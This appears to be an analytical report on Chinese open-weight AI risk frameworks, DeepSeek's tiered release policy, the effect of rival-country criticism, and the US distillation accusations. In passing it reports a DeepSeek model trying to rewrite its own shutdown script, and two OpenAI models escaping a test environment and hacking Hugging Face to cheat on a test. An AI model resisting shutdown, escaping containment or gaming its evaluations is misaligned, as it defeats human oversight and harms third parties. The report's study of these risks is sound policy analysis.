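The pledge had little visible effect on DeepSeek's releases. The company published R1 a month after the announcement but did not describe its safety tests until that September. When it released V3.2 in December 2025, Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* observed that the company did not appear to have run any safety tests before deployment. It may have run some privately, but the pledge included a promise of transparency.

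### Red lines return in Shanghai

Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, restored the red lines in their *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, first published in July 2025 and now at version 2.0. The framework covers a model's whole life in six stages, from identifying risks to governing them.

In the framework, a red line is an outcome that nobody should accept, and a yellow line is an early warning that a developer needs stronger precautions. A model then falls into a green, yellow or red zone. Developers can deploy a green-zone model with ordinary measures. A yellow-zone model needs extra safeguards and authorisation, and a red-zone model needs restrictions on deployment or even development.

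The assessor decides where a model falls by considering the deployment environment, the threat source and the enabling capability together. For example, the enabling capability might be turning a known software flaw into a working attack. A criminal gang that wants to use it is a threat source, and a hospital network that no one is watching is part of the deployment environment. The same capability is less dangerous if the developer can identify the model's users and block the gang.

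This framework, a Chinese document with a Chinese state-backed laboratory's name on it, restored the stop condition. But its yellow-zone precautions did not suit the companies that mattered most, the open-weight developers, very well. The precautions included checking who users are, filtering a paid service's inputs and outputs, and supervising where people deploy the model. A developer can do none of these once it has published the weights.

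### A version for open weights

In November 2026 Concordia AI and Z.ai, the company that had signed in Seoul two and a half years earlier, published a companion document for this case. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) goes through the same six stages and replaces the steps that depend on the developer's control with steps that don't.

They keep the Shanghai red lines and the three zones, but change what the zones mean for a release. A developer can publish the weights of a green-zone model only if the risk remains acceptable after someone has removed its safeguards. In the yellow zone, the developer restricts or stages the release, for example by giving the model to vetted researchers first or offering it through a paid service while it decides whether to publish the weights. In the red zone, it suspends the release.

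Tse and colleagues also set a lower threshold for open-weight models than for closed ones. A company that hosts its model can assess it as customers will use it, with filters and monitoring in place. For open weights, they want the developer to assess the most that a skilled, well-funded team could get out of the model by retraining it. That team could then publish the version without safeguards for anyone to download. Tse and colleagues call worst-case testing, in which testers deliberately fine-tune the model for harm, a necessary step before release.

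The main addition to the three Shanghai factors is societal resilience, meaning a society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. It includes defences such as well-protected networks and checks by companies that sell synthetic DNA. A release crosses the threshold when the other three factors together exceed what society can absorb. The idea is sensible but awkward to apply, because posting weights online releases them in every country at once. A cautious developer would have to judge by the least prepared country, and no developer could measure that country's resilience with much confidence.

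The document also omits loss of control from the risks it examines, though the red lines it borrows from Shanghai still cover it. Tse and colleagues see no substantial evidence that publishing weights raises this risk more than offering a closed service does, and they promise to add loss of control if such evidence appears. Their reasoning is open to question, because a company can switch off a misbehaving model it hosts, but nobody can switch off every downloaded copy.

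Tse and colleagues give Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as their example of a staged release. Z.ai cited the danger of misuse and first let vetted security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings, then widened access and opened its paid service. They say Z.ai published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. This is the clearest case so far of a Chinese open-weight developer delaying the release of weights for a stated safety reason. However, Z.ai staff are among the authors, and Anthropic later complained that the model's safeguards were weak.

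The document is also guidance for developers in general. It does not commit Z.ai to do anything with its next model.

#### The people in between

The acknowledgements show how ideas moved between the two communities. Concordia AI co-hosted a workshop on open-weight risk in Paris, at the 2026 meeting of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. It held another at the World AI Conference in Shanghai with FAR.AI, an American safety research organisation. Stephen Casper, an MIT researcher who studies how easily people can strip the safeguards from open models, commented on the draft. The text relies heavily on this kind of research, including a finding that fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples defeated the best methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge.

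Five of the eight named contributors, including founder Brian Tse, work for Concordia AI, and the other three work for Z.ai. Concordia AI comes close to Acharya's description of a credible local promoter. It is based in Beijing and works with a state-backed laboratory, so a Chinese company can take its advice without appearing to give in to foreigners. It also knows the foreign research well enough to translate it into a form Chinese engineers can use. Some influence also seems to have run the other way, since foreign researchers at the workshops in Paris and Shanghai were discussing a problem with which Chinese developers had the most experience.

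### DeepSeek's policy of 3 December 2026

On the evening of 3 December 2026, DeepSeek posted a twelve-page summary of its policy on systemic risk in the "transparency centre" of its website. It was the company's first frontier safety policy. The next day, Guancha's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026) reported that the document had disappeared from the site, and described its contents from copies users had saved. DeepSeek does not seem to have explained the removal. The reason could be a change of mind, a correction or a fault on the website.

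DeepSeek begins the policy by saying that it will keep publishing open weights and does not regard openness as a risk in itself. It then assesses downloadable weights separately from services offered through its website or API. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) points out that approval for one channel does not carry over to the other, so DeepSeek could offer a model as a service and never publish its weights.

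#### Four areas and three questions

DeepSeek tests for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. In each area, its evaluators ask what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available precautions reduce the risk enough. The distinction between ability and tendency matters most for loss of control. In *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, 刘 (2026) distinguishes a model that can deceive people but shows no inclination to do so from one that does deceive them.

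Before publishing weights, DeepSeek also tests the model without the filters that protect its online service, because people who download the weights can run it without them. Concordia AI had just found that, in one test, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the filters and 12% of the time with them.

Testing without filters is still milder than the worst case that Tse and colleagues describe, because it tests the model as DeepSeek made it, and an attacker would retrain it first. None of the press accounts of the policy mentions a test after hostile fine-tuning. A model that passed because it refused dangerous requests might fail within an hour of release if someone trained the refusals away. DeepSeek's tests of raw ability could reveal some of this risk if its evaluators get past the refusals.

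#### The three tiers

DeepSeek places each model in one of three tiers for each risk area by comparing it with the strongest available open-weight models and with the leading models that companies offer only through controlled services. A model's overall ranking does not affect its tier, according to the Beijing News report *DeepSeek为开源划分"门槛"* (2026).

| Tier | How the model compares in a risk area | What DeepSeek must do before publishing weights |
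|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Complete the normal assessment |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the closed frontier | Analyse the red lines, apply precautions, test without filters, consider a staged release, and get the ethics committee's approval |
| L3 | Equal to or above the closed frontier | Withhold the weights unless the analysis shows a safety margin below the red lines, which DeepSeek records internally |

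DeepSeek takes its red-line analysis from Shanghai, using the five red lines of Framework 2.0 and the same three factors of environment, threat and capability. It records how severe and how likely each harm is, how uncertain the estimate is and why, what this model would add to the existing risk, and how such additions build up over time, according to Zhidongxi's *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (2026), the fullest account of the document. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek will not go ahead. Its options include pausing the release, substituting another version and removing the dangerous capability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

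So the stop condition remained. Its exception is similar to one in the Seoul Commitments, which allowed a company to proceed if it could bring the risk below its threshold.

For L2 models, DeepSeek gives priority to the few precautions that still work after release. Tse and colleagues regard filtering hazardous material out of the training data as one of the most durable, because nobody can reactivate knowledge that the model never acquired. DeepSeek says it checks and cleans its training data, although Zhidongxi does not specify in its account whether this includes removing material such as detailed virology.

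Another precaution, DeepSeek's licence and terms of use, looks weaker. According to Zhidongxi, these are supposed to cover the harms in the policy, but ChinaTechNews expects the company to keep using the MIT licence, which doesn't restrict use. To cover those harms, DeepSeek would have to add separate terms or change the licence.

#### Who decides

A new ethics committee oversees the policy and must approve the weights of any model in L2 or L3, as Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) reports. It has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs, from management and from the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and it can invite outside experts. Its name matches that of the ethics committees that Chinese rules already require of companies doing sensitive research. DeepSeek thus grafted a foreign idea about release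 decisions onto a body that Chinese regulators recognise.

ChinaTechNews also reports that DeepSeek keeps the teams that evaluate models separate from those that manage releases. The committee is less independent, because it includes people whose job is to ship products and no outsider has a permanent seat. The lawyers and safety staff could still object, but an employee who wanted to delay a flagship model would be arguing with senior colleagues in private.

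#### What outsiders will see

DeepSeek promises to publish a model card with every general-purpose release. Besides the usual details about the model's size, licence, training data and limits, the card will state that DeepSeek assessed the model under the policy. It will also list the risk areas covered, summarise the results, including any from outside testers, and give the reasons for releasing the model. DeepSeek would then be voluntarily disclosing much the same information that a model hub could require.

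The most important judgements will remain private. ChinaTechNews found that the policy sets no fixed numerical limits and does not promise to publish the full analysis of the safety margin for the strongest models. DeepSeek relies on expert judgement for both the limits and the margin. A reader of the model card could learn that the company found the margin sufficient without learning its size or the limit it was measured against.

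### What a relative threshold does

The tiers depend on other companies' models as much as on DeepSeek's. Let *s* be the candidate's score in one risk area, *O* the score of the strongest open-weight model and *F* the score of the closed frontier. The candidate is in

L1 if *s* < *O*, L2 if *O* ≤ *s* < *F*, and L3 if *s* ≥ *F*.

The table applies this rule to hacking ability on a scale from 0 to 100. DeepSeek has published no such scale, so the numbers are invented.

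| Situation | *O* | *F* | *s* | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek finishes a model | 60 | 80 | 66 | L2 |
| A rival publishes open weights that score 70 | 70 | 80 | 66 | L1 |
| No rival publishes, and DeepSeek's next model scores 82 | 60 | 80 | 82 | L3 |
| An American company then launches a closed model that scores 90 | 60 | 90 | 82 | L2 |

DeepSeek's model is the same in the first and second rows and can break into the same networks. But in the second row, DeepSeek no longer needs a red-line analysis or the committee's approval for hacking risks. It still needs both if the model remains in L2 for biology, so a rival has to beat the model in all four areas to remove these requirements completely.

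One respectable argument for this, from Tse and colleagues, is that a release adds little risk if it offers only what people can already get cheaply elsewhere. If criminals can download a model that scores 70, withholding one that scores 66 protects almost nobody and deprives honest users of it. Reasoning like DeepSeek's also appears in a *Safety and Security Framework* (2025) on the website of METR, an American evaluation group. It requires certain protections against theft of unreleased weights only when the model is at least as capable as some open-weight model on the market.

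The argument works best when the two models are true substitutes. If DeepSeek's model ran on much cheaper computers than the rival's, or were easier to retrain, it would reach people the rival's did not. The scores are also uncertain. If each has a standard error of 3 points, the standard error of the difference is √(3² + 3²), or about 4.2 points, so a gap of 4 points is less than one standard error. If nothing else favours either model, there is roughly one chance in six that DeepSeek's model is actually stronger and belongs in L2. The choice of tests also matters, since a disagreement like the one between DeepSeek and CAISI over V4 could easily move a model down a tier.

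How much such a rule restrains releases depends on who else has one. If every open-weight developer followed DeepSeek's policy, no L1 release could raise *O*, because an L1 model is by definition weaker than one already available. Each advance in dangerous ability would need an L2 or L3 review by the developer releasing it. But if one strong developer has no rule, it can raise *O* whenever it likes, and the careful developers can then release anything weaker than its model without a special review.

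A series of careful decisions could have the same result. Open models could climb from 60 to 64, 68 and 72, with each committee correctly judging that its own model added little. Tse and colleagues warn about this accumulation, and DeepSeek includes it in its risk estimates. Under the policy, someone would still have to decide when the total had become too high, and they could not determine that by comparing a new model with the latest open one.

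The top threshold, L3, also depends on how fast American companies advance. If they slow down, *F* stops rising and a Chinese model reaches L3 sooner. This could happen soon, since 刘 reports that Anthropic has postponed the start of training for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 to improve its safeguards. If American companies speed up, *F* rises faster and DeepSeek's rule becomes looser. The policy therefore lets Western developers influence DeepSeek's release decisions through the models they launch, even if no one at DeepSeek cares what those developers think.

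### Where the words came from

The four risk areas look like a compromise between several texts. The EU published the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) to help developers show that they comply with the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. Its safety and security chapter covers the most capable of these models.

| Risk | EU code | Shanghai framework 2.0 | Concordia AI and Z.ai | DeepSeek |
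|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | Yes | No separate red line | No separate red line | No |
| Large-scale manipulation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Loss of control | Yes | Yes | Red lines only | Yes |

DeepSeek follows the Shanghai framework in leaving out radiological and nuclear weapons and, unlike the Z.ai document, treats loss of control as a full risk area. But its definitions are much closer to those in the EU code. DeepSeek considers whether a model lowers the barriers to the design, development, acquisition, release, distribution and use of chemical or biological weapons, and the EU code lists the same six stages in the same order. Both define loss of control as people's inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and both list self-reasoning, self-replication,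 self-improvement, deception, resistance to changed goals, and power-seeking.

Two groups of experts could easily arrive at the same four dangers independently, but they would be very unlikely to produce the same lists in the same order. Some of DeepSeek's wording must therefore come from the EU code or from a text that shares its source.

The defence of openness has a different origin. DeepSeek lists five benefits of openness: faster research, economic innovation, transparency, local control of data, and customisable defences that make society less dependent on any single point of failure. In their opening summary, Tse and colleagues list the same five in the same order and in nearly the same words. Their document came out before DeepSeek's, though both could have drawn on an earlier draft by Concordia AI.

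These matches show that foreign safety norms reached a Chinese developer's rulebook, and that much of the content passed through Concordia AI. DeepSeek did not necessarily have European law in mind. It could have picked up the European definitions from Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy that had used the EU's term "systemic risk" in the title of its own assessment.

### Why DeepSeek acted

Western criticism is one possible explanation for DeepSeek's policy. Transformer attacked the release of V3.2 in December 2025, and the Future of Life Institute gave DeepSeek a failing grade in July 2026. The policy came five months after the grade, which is long enough for a company to react, and it addresses several of the complaints, above all the lack of published tests. But DeepSeek had ignored similar complaints for more than a year, and the institute also failed the American company xAI and the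 French company Mistral. If the grade did influence DeepSeek, something must have made the company more sensitive to criticism than before.

The example of Western peers could have influenced DeepSeek more than their criticism did. Chinese reports mentioned the policy alongside two recent announcements. On 18 November OpenAI said it had paused some internal training to meet its safety standards, and on 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves. Unless DeepSeek worked extraordinarily fast, these announcements came too late to have prompted a twelve-page policy and a standing committee, but they may have affected when it published the policy.

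European law gives DeepSeek a more practical motive. The AI Act's exemptions for open-source models do not cover those with systemic risk, so publishing weights does not free a leading developer from its duties. DeepSeek's title, definitions and decision to publish a summary resemble those of a company preparing for the EU code. But the code is voluntary, and following it does not prove compliance with the Act. The motive would also be stronger for a company with large sales in Europe, whereas DeepSeek gives its weights away.

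Chinese officials had been paying more attention to the same dangers. Xi spoke of loss of control in July, and the October export draft covered models near the top of world rankings. Guancha reports that Alibaba and Tencent recently announced steps to reduce the hacking abilities of their advanced models because of the risks of open release. Since three large companies acted in the same season, a shared cause is more likely than a sudden concern for reputation at each one.

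The policy's content fits this explanation less well. China's binding rules mainly concern forbidden content, but none of DeepSeek's four areas covers political speech. The company may deal with that elsewhere, since a policy on catastrophic risk needn't cover everything. But if officials had dictated the document, it would probably reflect more of their priorities. The policy also disappeared from the website a day later, which would be odd if Beijing had ordered its publication and somewhat less odd if DeepSeek had published it without asking.

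Rising capability is another cause the three companies share. An open model that can attack a weakly defended network on its own creates a problem that did not exist when DeepSeek signed the 2024 pledge. Even a company with no critics would have reason to care, because a disaster traced to its model could bring lawsuits, lost customers and a ban at home. Capability explains why developers would act in 2026 rather than 2024, but not why DeepSeek chose these particular categories or why Mistral had published no framework by the summer.

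Concordia AI's influence explains the policy's categories well. Concordia AI wrote or co-wrote the texts from which DeepSeek took its red lines and its defence of openness, and it was evaluating DeepSeek's model in the months before the policy appeared. Its influence explains the timing less well, because it had been offering Chinese companies similar advice while DeepSeek had not published a policy. Most likely, stronger models and official attention gave DeepSeek a reason to want a policy, and Concordia AI had one ready in a form that an open-weight developer could accept. Foreign researchers contributed much to the policy's content, but the evidence that their disapproval made DeepSeek adopt it is much weaker.

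Adopting the policy was also easy. Concordia AI had found DeepSeek's August model below the best models in every area it tested, so the strictest tier would not have applied to anything DeepSeek had published.

### Evidence that would separate the causes

It would help to know when DeepSeek set up its committee. A committee formed before the summer could not be a response to the July grade or the October export list, while one formed in November would suggest that recent events prompted it. Drafts of the policy would be even more useful, particularly if they showed whether the European definitions came directly from the code or through Concordia AI.

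If Chinese developers with hardly any European users adopt similar policies, European law is probably not the main reason for them. If developers outside China with equally strong open models also adopt them, Chinese regulation is unlikely to be the main reason either. If the policy returns to DeepSeek's website in a changed form, the changes may show whom the company was trying to satisfy.

Suppose a rival's release moves a DeepSeek model from L2 to L1 while the committee is still reviewing it. This loophole in the rule would let DeepSeek stop the review and publish the model. If DeepSeek finished the review anyway, its staff would presumably care about what the review found, and not only about complying with the policy.

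DeepSeek has not yet released a model under the policy, so nobody knows how it will behave when following the rules is against its interests. The clearest test would be a model that Chinese officials were willing to license and European law allowed, but that DeepSeek withheld anyway. Even then, outsiders would struggle to tell whether DeepSeek feared misuse or wanted revenue, because it now has paying customers and outside investors and could be keeping its best model for its paid service. The promised model card comes with a release, so a withheld model might never get one, and the analysis that could reveal the motive would stay in DeepSeek's internal records.

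## When the criticism comes from a rival country

Much of the criticism of Chinese developers comes from American agencies and companies that also want to stay ahead of them. An engineer in Hangzhou who reads that her employer's model is unsafe, or that its abilities were copied from an American model, may reasonably wonder whether the critic is worried about the model or the competition. Political scientists have studied the same problem between governments, mostly in disputes over human rights.

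### Why a rival's blame costs little

In an essay for Public Seminar, Rochelle Terman of the University of Chicago argues that the effect of public shaming depends on the relationship between the critic and the target. Governments condemn rivals more often and more harshly than friends because they have no valued relationship with rivals to protect. The target gains little by complying with a rival, and it can tell others that the critic only wants to hurt it. A friend's criticism is more believable because the friend risks something by speaking up. For her book, *The Geopolitics of Shaming*, Terman examined how governments responded to criticism in the UN Human Rights Council's regular reviews of each country. She found that shaming had different results among friends than among rivals, according to a review in the Australian magazine Inside Story.

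Defying a rival can even bring political benefits. Terman's example is Uganda's 2009 anti-homosexuality bill, some versions of which included the death penalty. Western governments condemned it and suspended aid. Many Ugandans came to see the bill as a symbol of independence, and parliament passed it unanimously, although by Terman's account the president had wanted a milder one.

Under the earlier rule for several audiences, a rival's criticism is weak because people discount it, which keeps the loss of regard *lᵢ* small. They may also admire the developer for standing firm, which would increase the approval *A*. Terman's theory also implies that the most persuasive critics have the most reason to keep quiet. Hugging Face is probably the closest thing to a friend that Chinese developers have among Western institutions, but if it criticized them, it would risk losing some of its most popular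 models.

### How Chinese readers react

In *Citizens and Condemnation* (2018), the political scientist Jamie Gruffydd-Jones tested part of this argument in China. He collected 1,337 instances of foreign criticism of the country's human rights record from 1979 to 2011 and checked which ones the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, had reported. It had reported 228. American criticism was the most likely to appear, and criticism from non-Western countries was less than a tenth as likely. In the four weeks after a clash between China and the United States, the paper reported about five times as much American criticism as at other times. It almost never reported criticism that revealed specific abuses.

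Gruffydd-Jones suspected that the party passed on American criticism because it made readers more loyal. In February 2016 he surveyed 1,200 Chinese internet users, divided at random into three groups. One group read that an American spokeswoman had criticised women's rights in China and called on the government to improve them. Another read the same words attributed to an African Union spokeswoman, and the third read nothing. He then asked everyone whether women's rights in China were good enough.

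The American criticism reduced discontent by about 6.6 percentage points compared with the group that read nothing, and willingness to sign a petition by about 7.7 points. If the American criticism had no effect, a difference in discontent this large would appear by chance in about one in fifty such studies. The African Union's criticism had no measurable effect.

At the end of the survey, Gruffydd-Jones told respondents who had read criticism that the spokeswoman blamed the Chinese government, not the Chinese people. When he asked about women's rights again, the effect of the American criticism had disappeared. This suggests that people had been defending their country more than their rulers, although answering the same question twice may also have changed their replies.

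Such experiments may exaggerate the backlash, because they make people read criticism they would normally skip. Gruffydd-Jones examined this problem in *Who Reads Criticism Matters* (2026), using a June 2021 survey of 1,163 Chinese internet users. Respondents first chose which of three articles they would like to read, one of which reported American criticism of China's early response to COVID-19. Regardless of their choice, he then randomly assigned each person either the article about American criticism or one about monster movies.

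About a third had chosen the criticism. They were less nationalistic on average, and reading it had almost no effect on them. Among the others, reading it raised satisfaction with the central government by 3 percentage points and with local government by 4.8. But it barely changed their opinion of the COVID-19 response itself, and it made them 5 to 6 points more willing to support an independent inquiry.

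### From governments to AI developers

Both researchers studied human rights, so applying their findings to AI developers is an inference. Gruffydd-Jones measured public opinion of the government, whereas a developer cares about the opinions of recruits, customers, investors and officials. A shift of a few points in a survey is also a much smaller change than a decision to delay a model.

Engineers differ from his respondents in ways that should weaken the backlash. They can check a criticism by downloading the model and rerunning the test, which isn't possible with a spokeswoman's general remark about women's rights. Many also read foreign research by choice, which makes them more like the people who chose the critical article and barely reacted to it. But DeepSeek has become a source of national pride, so criticism of the company may feel like criticism of China.

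A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could show Chinese engineers a bad safety result, tell some that it came from an American agency and others that it came from a Chinese tester, and ask whether the developer should have delayed the release. Until someone does this, the best evidence comes from real disputes, where many other things vary along with the source of the criticism.

### The distillation accusations

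The largest of these disputes is about distillation. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller ones, but American companies object when a competitor trains on their models' outputs without permission.

OpenAI and Anthropic both accused Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of large-scale distillation early in 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published on 23 February, Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies had allegedly gone through resellers.

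Anthropic said it had identified the companies from network addresses, technical data attached to the requests, and information from other firms. Some of the data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic launched a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax allegedly moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Seven months later, Anthropic published further figures in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

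| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | More than 12.1 million in 14 days in July |
| Moonshot | More than 3.4 million | More than 23 million from May to July |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | No count |
| Alibaba | Not accused | More than 151 million from May to July |
| Z.ai | Not accused | More than 3.4 million in 17 days in June and July |

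These figures suggest that public accusation did not deter the companies. DeepSeek's traffic over two weeks in July was about 80 times the total for which Anthropic had criticised it in February. A rough comparison suggests that Alibaba's daily rate rose. eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* reports that, in a letter to two senators on 10 June, Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June to people linked to Alibaba, or about 640,000 a day. Even if all of those exchanges fell in May and June, the September total leaves at least 122 million for the following 56 days, or about 2.2 million a day.

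Anthropic may have become better at recognising the traffic, which would make the growth look larger than it was. Some of the later exchanges came from the Chinese companies' own customers, as described below. Still, nothing suggests that the traffic declined after the accusations.

Outsiders cannot check most of this evidence, so a sceptical engineer in Beijing has to trust a competitor. In the disputes over copied weights, anyone could compare the files, but here Anthropic holds the records of who used Claude. It has good reasons to keep them private, because publishing them in full would expose customers and help distillers avoid detection.

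### From a complaint to threatened sanctions

Anthropic linked its complaint to American policy from the start. In February it argued that distillation lets Chinese companies get around export controls on advanced chips, and that the controls were therefore more necessary than they looked. It also argued that distilled models are unlikely to keep the safeguards of the originals. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that in July Anthropic urged tighter controls because Chinese rivals were closing the gap. The safety argument may be right, but Anthropic would gain commercially if the government acted on it.

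The American government took up the accusation in April, when Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, described industrial-scale campaigns by entities based mainly in China. He also warned that distillation could remove safeguards that keep a model's answers "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking", a concern more about politics than weapons. The State Department then asked its diplomats to raise the matter with other governments, according to TechRadar.

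Washington had few legal tools ready. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Anthropic's Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*, pointed out in June that existing export controls did not cover unauthorised distillation. That month, the government had also reportedly come close to putting DeepSeek on the Entity List, which restricts American exports to named organisations. The stated reason was that DeepSeek had helped China's military and intelligence services. According to Collins (2026), in *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China's military and intelligence*, the government did not list it because the White House wanted to avoid raising tensions with China. By July, the United States was threatening sanctions on Chinese AI companies and Beijing was promising to retaliate, according to Semafor.

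In a joint warning published on 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.ai and StepFun of making distillation the core of their development strategy (CyberScoop, *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models*). The agencies thought Beijing tacitly encouraged the practice but did not direct it.

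No sanctions on the developers had followed by mid-October. In *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, Zhou (2026) describes a response of technical defences, bans on government purchases and support for American open models. In November the Commerce Department went further, restricting Chinese companies' use of large numbers of advanced American chips in foreign data centres through a licence requirement. The requirement applies to Chinese companies in general, so a developer cannot avoid it by giving up distillation.

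### How the labs and Beijing replied

None of the three companies accused in February had responded when TechInformed reported the accusation, but the Chinese government replied for them. In April, its embassy in Washington called the White House's claims "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. A foreign ministry spokeswoman rejected the September warning in similar terms, according to *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (Stan, 2026).

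The commerce ministry gave a longer answer, which the state news agency published as *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry defended distillation as a neutral technique and accused Washington of double standards, because some American companies had disclosed that they distilled Chinese models. It threatened countermeasures but also offered to discuss AI with the United States. It did not respond to the claim that distillation removes safeguards.

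The charge of double standards is partly fair. As CyberScoop notes, American AI companies face lawsuits from authors, artists and news organisations over their own use of other people's work. But Chinese open-weight developers generally let others build on their models, whereas Anthropic forbids the use it complained about and blocks access from China. The accusation of fraudulent accounts is also separate from whether distillation is acceptable.

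State media reported the American accusation together with the rebuttal, as the *People's Daily* had often done with human rights criticism. Chen and Li (2026) covered both in the *Global Times* article *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* on the night of the ministry's statement. This is weak evidence of a propaganda strategy, because the article was in English and the story was important news anyway.

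DeepSeek had been more forthcoming during *Nature*'s review of R1, when it denied deliberate distillation and offered evidence. Answering the referees could help it publish in a famous journal, while answering Anthropic had no comparable benefit and might have provided evidence for sanctions. The September warning also lists American models that DeepSeek allegedly used to train R1 and another model. One of them, xAI's Grok 4, came out about six months after R1, so the allegation about Grok 4 must concern a later version of R1 or a later model. If the agencies also meant the original R1, their claim conflicts with what DeepSeek told the referees.

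### The breach of Hugging Face

The breach of Hugging Face in July gave critics of the American companies an argument of their own. The two OpenAI models that escaped from their test environment broke in through previously unknown software flaws to cheat on the test they were taking. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, blamed engineering mistakes. Stan reports that Delangue later told an American television programme, "We defended ourselves with an open model", and said that guardrails would have made this defence impossible with a commercial service.

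The story was awkward for anyone who wanted Chinese developers to copy American safeguards, because those safeguards had hindered the victim, Hugging Face, in its investigation. Hugging Face had relied instead on GLM 5.2, which CAISI criticized that same month for complying with requests to help with attacks.

Delangue used the incident to argue more broadly that Chinese developers progress faster because they build on one another's work, while American ones work in "silos". That argument also suits his own business. OpenAI's models escaped during a test, but if anything, the breach strengthens the case for testing models that can hack, and for doing so in a more secure environment.

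American criticism of GLM can still be true despite the breach, since a company that fails to contain its own model can be right about someone else's. But hypocrisy makes a critic less persuasive. Gruffydd-Jones also interviewed 100 people in China, and many thought the African Union was sincerely concerned about Chinese women but dismissed its criticism because of Africa's own problems with gender equality.

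Some of the dispute over Chinese models concerns where data goes. In Semafor's report, the China technology specialist Samm Sacks argues that safety depends on who owns and operates the server, not on who made the model. Hugging Face, for example, could use GLM without sending its attack logs to China. This argument addresses a customer's fear of spying, but not the risk of an attacker running the same weights on a private server.

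### Reviewers, competitors and governments

The same criticism can get different responses depending on whether it comes from a peer reviewer, a competitor or a government. A reviewer can deny a developer a publication but usually gains little if the developer fails. A competitor may have information nobody else has, such as who used its service, but it profits when customers distrust a rival. A government can restrict sales or chips, so people may read even its careful technical findings as preparation for restrictions.

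Suppose an engineer thinks there is an even chance that her company's model has a serious flaw. A neutral reviewer would report such a flaw 80% of the time if it existed and 10% of the time if it didn't. After a report from that reviewer, she should believe in the flaw with probability

0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1) ≈ 89%.

A rival might report it 90% of the time if it existed but 60% of the time if it didn't, because the accusation is useful either way. Its report should raise her belief only to

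0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 60%.

These numbers are invented, but they show why a reasonable person might discount a rival's report without any nationalist feeling. Her belief should rise to about 92% if the neutral reviewer then confirmed the report with an independent test, but it should hardly move if the rival's government repeated the claim from the same records.

The American warning on distillation may be partly this kind of repetition. Anthropic said in February that it was sharing technical indicators with the authorities, so the agencies' conclusions may rest in part on its data. The agencies accused more companies and covered more American models than Anthropic had, so they presumably had other sources too. Outsiders can't tell how much the agencies' accusation adds to Anthropic's without seeing the evidence.

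Safety tests on downloadable weights are easier to trust, because a Chinese laboratory can repeat them. Two recent findings also deserve more weight than their sources alone would justify. The British and American institutes that tested Kimi K3 are government bodies, but they described specific tasks and also reported what the model could not do. Anthropic competes with the developer of GLM-5.3, but outside tests of the previous version lend support to its complaint about the model.

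The most promising approach is probably for a Chinese tester to confirm a foreign finding. Concordia AI found weaknesses in DeepSeek's safeguards a year after CAISI did, and it is harder to dismiss as a rival or accuse of applying a Western standard. Gruffydd-Jones similarly recommends that neutral critics take the lead on human rights and name specific abuses and individual leaders.

American officials did much the opposite with distillation. Anthropic had named companies and described specific campaigns. The agencies also named companies, but according to the NSA announcement, the title of their document begins "China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies", and they presented distillation as central to those companies' development. Chinese readers could easily take this as an accusation against the whole industry. Even NeurIPS, a scientific conference, had provoked a boycott in March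 with a rule that looked like American policy.

### Customers, regulators and denied access

A rival's accusation can still matter to people who have no interest in the rivalry, and one in Anthropic's September report seems to be an example. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days and showed customers the answers as if Kimi had written them. DeepSeek allegedly did the same to some users of programming tools. The forwarded material included companies' internal documents and working passwords.

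A customer doesn't need to side with the United States to object to this. European regulators could investigate it under privacy law, and they could demand the companies' own records, which would be a much better test than asking the public to trust Anthropic. Chinese officials have a reason to care as well, since some of the data allegedly came from a large state-owned company and ended up with an American one. Moonshot and DeepSeek could then face consequences at home because of an accusation from abroad. (People who run downloaded copies of Kimi or DeepSeek on their own machines would not have been affected.)

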